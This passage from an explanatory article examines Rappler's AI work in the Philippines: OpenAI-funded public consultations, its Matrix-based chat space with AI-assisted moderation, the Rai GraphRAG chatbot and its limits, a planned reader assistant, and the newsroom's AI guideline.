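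Part of the reason may be that OpenAI found Rappler's results difficult to use. OpenAI had limited the grants to questions about how models behave, since it could change a model to follow a proposed rule and compare the two versions. Rappler invited people to discuss "How should AI be governed?", and at the launch it spoke of helping legislators write laws. A proposal on who is liable for harm may be useful to a senator, but OpenAI can't train it into ChatGPT. Other teams also provided figures that a company could act on more easily. For example, every guideline from Collective Dialogues' sessions in the United States had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

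*Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment, which draws on public input, among the feedback mechanisms OpenAI is still investing in. But nothing published in 2025 or 2026 connects a change in any OpenAI model to the Rappler sessions.

Hapal told DW Akademie that Rappler had "a lot of conversations" with OpenAI during the project, but that "in the end nothing concrete has come out". He was answering a question about whether Rappler's technical skill had made it an attractive partner for Big Tech, and had just said that technology companies had reached deals with some American newsrooms but weren't interested in doing so in the Philippines. He most likely meant that the grant had not led to a lasting partnership, rather than that OpenAI had ignored what Filipinos had told it.

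### Local governments, paying clients and the case for surveys

The tool was more useful in the Philippines, where it led to Rappler's paid market research and gave local governments a way to consult their constituents. Hapal said these governments then "came up with local policies", but he did not identify either the governments or the policies, so outsiders cannot check how much the consultations influenced the policies.

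Work for governments raises a harder question than the OpenAI project did, because the results may influence actual decisions. Lazar and Manuali, the philosophers who described aiDialogue's voting step, argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decision-making. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. By that standard, a council is fairly safe if it uses Rai to hear from more residents and then debates the matter itself. If officials just adopt the drafts, the model's output in effect determines which residents' views count, because any summary leaves things out.

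DW Akademie asked Hapal whether traditional representative surveys weren't more reliable. He replied that surveys "have their limitations, too" and that Rappler's method could complement them with qualitative information. This answer is sensible, but it claims less than Rappler did in 2023, when it wrote that its process combined the quantitative nature of survey research with the depth of focus groups. Fifteen self-selected groups can't provide the quantitative half. A focus group may reveal that most objections to a new road concern one dangerous junction, but it takes a survey to estimate what share of the town objects.

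It isn't clear whether anyone still uses aiDialogue. The last consultations with a published date took place in November 2023. Hapal spoke of the tool in the present tense, as something Rappler was "experimenting with", probably at least a year after the OpenAI sessions. He also described the Rai chatbot as part of Rappler's app, a version that GIJN's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting* dates to October 2024. GIJN, writing in 2025, treats the focus group moderator as the experiment from which the chatbot grew.

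## Building a news platform with AI, and his views on Big Tech

In his interview with DW Akademie, the media development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Hapal explained why Rappler was building its own platform. The interview is undated but almost certainly took place between October 2024 and September 2025. Hapal says readers already use the Rai chatbot, which Rappler launched in October 2024. He also says he hopes other newsrooms will join the platform, and three Philippine news organisations did so on 28 September 2025.

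### Why a newsroom would want its own platform

Hapal said newsrooms depend too much on Facebook, and that Rappler's traffic from it had "dropped significantly over the past year". In his view, the big platforms have given up on working with newsrooms, so newsrooms have no choice but to bring readers directly to their own platforms. He also wanted such a platform so that people could discuss the news without harassment or fear, in a space that journalists moderate.

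Hapal gave no figures for the drop. In GIJN's 2024 interview *How Rappler Is Building Its Own Communities to Counter AI*, Ressa said that Meta, Facebook's owner, had begun "choking" traffic to news sites, causing a worldwide fall of 50 to 85%. This supports Hapal's account of a drop, but the range covers news sites in general, and Ressa did not give a figure for Rappler.

After the online attacks of 2016, Rappler shifted its focus from social media to search, which seemed more predictable. By 2024, according to Ressa, search brought in 50 to 60% of its traffic. Rappler had replaced much of its dependence on Facebook with dependence on Google, just as Google began to answer questions with AI summaries above its links. Ressa cited an estimate that AI search would cut traffic by at least another 30%.

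### Communities, Matrix and Muni

Rappler released its Communities app on 20 December 2023. The app has chat rooms on the subjects Rappler covers, which anyone who registers can join for free. After a ban on e-bikes on major roads in Manila was announced, reporters asked readers in one chat room what they thought and quoted the replies (Thorpe, 2024, *Rappler invests in community to support the future of news*).

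Rappler built the app on Matrix, an open protocol, or published set of rules, that any developer can use to make chat software. A Gmail user can email someone whose employer runs its own mail server because both servers follow the same rules. Similarly, a newspaper in Cebu could run its own Matrix server, keep its readers' accounts there, and still let them talk in a room that Rappler started. The two servers would exchange messages, and each would keep a copy of the conversation. If the newspaper later fell out with Rappler, it would still have its accounts and its copy, whereas a newsroom that loses its Facebook page also loses its followers.

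So far Rappler has made little visible use of this. Ressa wanted four news sites in different parts of the world to connect through Matrix by the end of 2024. The partners who joined in September 2025 were all Philippine: the newspapers SunStar Cebu and Daily Guardian, and the Philippine Press Institute, an association with 65 members. According to SunStar's *Philippine news groups launch public chat rooms to strengthen local journalism* (2025), the partners' readers had to download Rappler's app to use the rooms on a phone. In June 2026, bots for six local news outlets were posting in the Press Institute's room, all from accounts on a single server named after Rappler. This arrangement suits a small newspaper without engineers but makes it dependent on Rappler, though Matrix would let it set up its own server later.

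Hapal said that an AI checks messages around the clock against the community guidelines and flags possible violations, and a human moderator then decides what to do. The moderators are Rappler staff, including journalists, and they can ban people for serious offences. For example, if a reader quoted the insult "presstitute" to complain about it, software might flag the word, but a person would see that the message was harmless.

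Thorpe's account differs slightly in that, in April 2024, members could appeal to a human if they thought the AI had wrongly blocked something, so the AI could evidently block some messages by itself. Either Rappler changed the system or Hapal simplified his description of it. A threat may stay up until a moderator sees it if the AI only flags messages, but if the AI can block them, an innocent message may stay blocked unless its author appeals. Rappler has not published figures on how often the AI makes either mistake.

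By 2026 Rappler had renamed the chat space Muni. In the App Store, Rappler describes Muni as a tab in its app, built on Matrix and ROOST, a set of open-source safety tools. On 3 December 2026, the link in the website menu above Du's *Social media, number of killings make Duterte ICC trial unique* (2026) was still labelled "Communities", but its address contained "muni".

DW Akademie introduced Hapal as someone developing "new digital exchange spaces", so he clearly worked on Muni, probably on the technical side. But no source shows that he leads it. In 2024 the community lead was Pia Ranada, a journalist who trained colleagues to run the chat rooms.

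### A small public sphere

The interviewer objected that all this would create "a rather small public sphere" and asked whether it was limited to Rappler's community. Hapal replied that he hoped to bring in other newsrooms so that their communities could talk to one another.

The Press Institute's arrival partly supports that reply, but adding newsrooms mostly brings in people who already follow the news. Ranada told Thorpe that Rappler was starting with "our fans, our loyal base". People who get their politics from the propaganda pages that Hapal used to map have little reason to sign up for a chat with Rappler's reporters. Even among loyal readers, Ranada found that rooms on softer subjects did better than expected. Rappler had assumed that justice and human rights would be the main draw. One room offers discount coupons from advertisers.

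Rappler has not published user numbers, and the available evidence is weak. The iPhone app had only eight ratings in November 2026, but most users never rate an app, and Apple counts ratings separately for each country. In the Press Institute's room on Rappler's platform, about 30 automated headlines appeared in a row on 12 June 2026 without a message from a reader. That day was a public holiday, and other rooms may be more active.

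VERA Files reported in September 2026 on a national survey in which 73.1% of Filipinos still regularly got news from social media, although 54.5% distrusted it. Respondents preferred television for credible information, so their distrust of social media may not lead them to Rappler.

### How Rai answers a question

The app's Rai is a chatbot that answers from Rappler's own reporting, unlike the aiDialogue moderator of the same name. Mendoza told GIJN that a central purpose was to give readers a reason to download the app. Rai draws on more than 400,000 stories, including ten years of work from Rappler's predecessor, Newsbreak, and on data from five national and local elections.

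A language model on its own can produce a plausible but wrong date or quotation, because it writes whatever its training makes likely. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces this risk by first finding relevant text and giving it to the model with the question. GraphRAG adds a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and events and the connections between them. Rappler built such a graph for Philippine politics in 2022.

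Suppose a reader asks, "Why can the International Criminal Court try Rodrigo Duterte if the Philippines has left the court?" (The question and the steps below are an illustration, not a recorded exchange.)

1. The software recognises Duterte and the court as entries in the graph, and follows their connections to related entries, such as the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the court.
2. It retrieves passages from Rappler's stories about the withdrawal and about the court's rulings on its jurisdiction.
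3. It sends the question and those passages to a language model, with instructions to answer only from them.
4. The model writes that the withdrawal took effect in March 2019 and that the court still claims jurisdiction over crimes committed before then. Rai adds links to the stories.

The graph helps in the first two steps because a relevant story may not contain the words the reader used. An article about the Rome Statute might never mention Duterte, so a search for his name would miss it.

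Mistakes remain possible at every step. The software could confuse Duterte with his daughter Sara, the vice president, and retrieve the wrong stories. The model could confuse the date the Philippines gave notice, in March 2018, with the date it left. Rai can also be out of date. It is supposed to take in new stories every 15 minutes, but GIJN found that a fault kept the latest ones out for several weeks in July 2025. During that time, a reader who asked about that week's hearing could have got an answer that was accurate only as of the previous month.

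Good retrieval can't correct for what Rappler chose to cover, either. Latanya Sweeney, head of Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab, told GIJN that a newsroom's chatbot may give a skewed picture of part of a government if the newsroom wrote mainly about its controversies. Rappler asks readers to email corrections of ordinary errors and promises to fix the source material if necessary, which should also improve later answers. Rai sometimes replies that it doesn't know, which is better than guessing, but no public test measures how often it is wrong.

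Hapal said at the launch that Rappler was "defining how newsrooms can harness data and AI to build public trust". He was more restrained in an interview with DW Akademie, saying the project was still at an early stage and that acceptance "seems to be OK".

### Helping readers who don't ask

Hapal's article on why readers leave describes a newer project, the Intelligent Reader Assistant, which would put context on the article page itself so that readers would not have to think to ask a chatbot for it. The assistant would explain an unfamiliar person or agency, suggest what to read next, and let readers follow a topic. When he wrote the article, Rappler had finished the designs but was still developing the features.

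Only about 15% of visits to Rappler involve more than one page. Before building anything, the team surveyed 336 site visitors and 100 registered users and subscribers. About two-thirds said they often or almost always needed more context for complex stories. When they didn't get it, more than half left to look for it elsewhere, and only about 8% gave up.

These answers support the idea that Rappler loses people who are still interested, but they don't show that an explanatory box would keep them. People often say they want a feature and then ignore it. About 80% were interested in following topics, for instance, yet most thought they could keep up with only one to three. The likely gain in traffic is also modest. If visits with more than one page average three pages (an assumed figure), raising their share of all visits from 15% to 20% would increase the overall average from 1.3 to 1.4 pages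 per visit, or about 8%. Hapal acknowledges that the team's theories could be wrong and plans to test each feature as Rappler releases it.

### Openness about data, and the AI guideline

When DW Akademie asked Hapal what matters most in governing AI, he answered with a rule for Rappler's own products: "We must be open about what data is used and what for." He did not say what the law should require of AI companies.

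Rai only partly meets that standard. Rappler explains clearly where Rai's answers come from, and says it sends the language model only the passages needed for each answer. It is less clear about readers' data. Rappler answers "Not at all" to the question of whether Rai tracks this data, then adds that its AI research team uses people's questions to improve the chatbot. According to the app's privacy label, which readers have to look up separately in the App Store, usage data may be used to track people across other companies' apps and websites. The label covers the whole app, which carries advertising, so the tracking may be unrelated to Rai.

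Hapal also told DW Akademie that Rappler was "the first to publish an AI guideline". That is wrong if he meant the first in the world. Rappler's guideline probably dates from September 2023, since Rappler filed the guideline's illustration under that month. Wired magazine had published its own that March, and a newsroom leader quoted in Columbia Journalism Review calls it "one of the first". The Associated Press followed in August.

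Rappler makes the narrower claim that it was the first newsroom in the Philippines to publish one, which is probably what Hapal meant. That may well be true, even though the Daily Guardian ran an article at about the same time headlined *PH's first journalism AI guidelines to launch this week*. The article is about guidelines linked to Internews, a non-profit that supports news media. Those could be the first guidelines for journalists in general, while Rappler's could be the first policy a newsroom published for itself.

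In the guideline, Rappler pledges to tell its audience how it uses AI tools, and to closely monitor and regularly review their use within the company. Senior editors must vet AI-generated images, which are not meant to replace the work of photojournalists and artists. AP was stricter and, according to Inquirer's *AP, other news organizations develop standards for use of AI in newsrooms*, ruled out AI-generated photos, video and audio unless they were themselves the subject of a story. No source credits Hapal with writing Rappler's guideline.

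### Deals with technology companies

Some American publishers have licensing deals with AI companies, which pay to use their articles. Hapal did not expect similar deals in the Philippines and pointed out that most of Big Tech's business is with other sectors.

His only example was the grant project, during which Rappler's conversations with OpenAI led to nothing concrete. He did not say whether the two discussed licensing, and OpenAI is only one company. Still, his view is plausible, because an AI company may see little to gain from paying for news about a smaller market, especially if it can already read much of that news online for free. Ressa complained that a news site can't really opt out of Google's AI without also giving up search. If both of them are right, a Philippine newsroom can lose readers to AI summaries of its own work and get nothing in return. Hapal's answer was to build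 direct readership.

Rappler still relies on technology companies. Readers get its app from Apple's and Google's stores, and Rai runs on existing language models, although Rappler designed it so it can switch between them. The Google News Initiative, Google's programme for supporting journalism, backs the scheme that helps pay for the Intelligent Reader Assistant, which is meant to give readers less reason to use Google. Hapal wrote in his article on the assistant that readers who want to go deeper into a story "have nowhere to go but Google".
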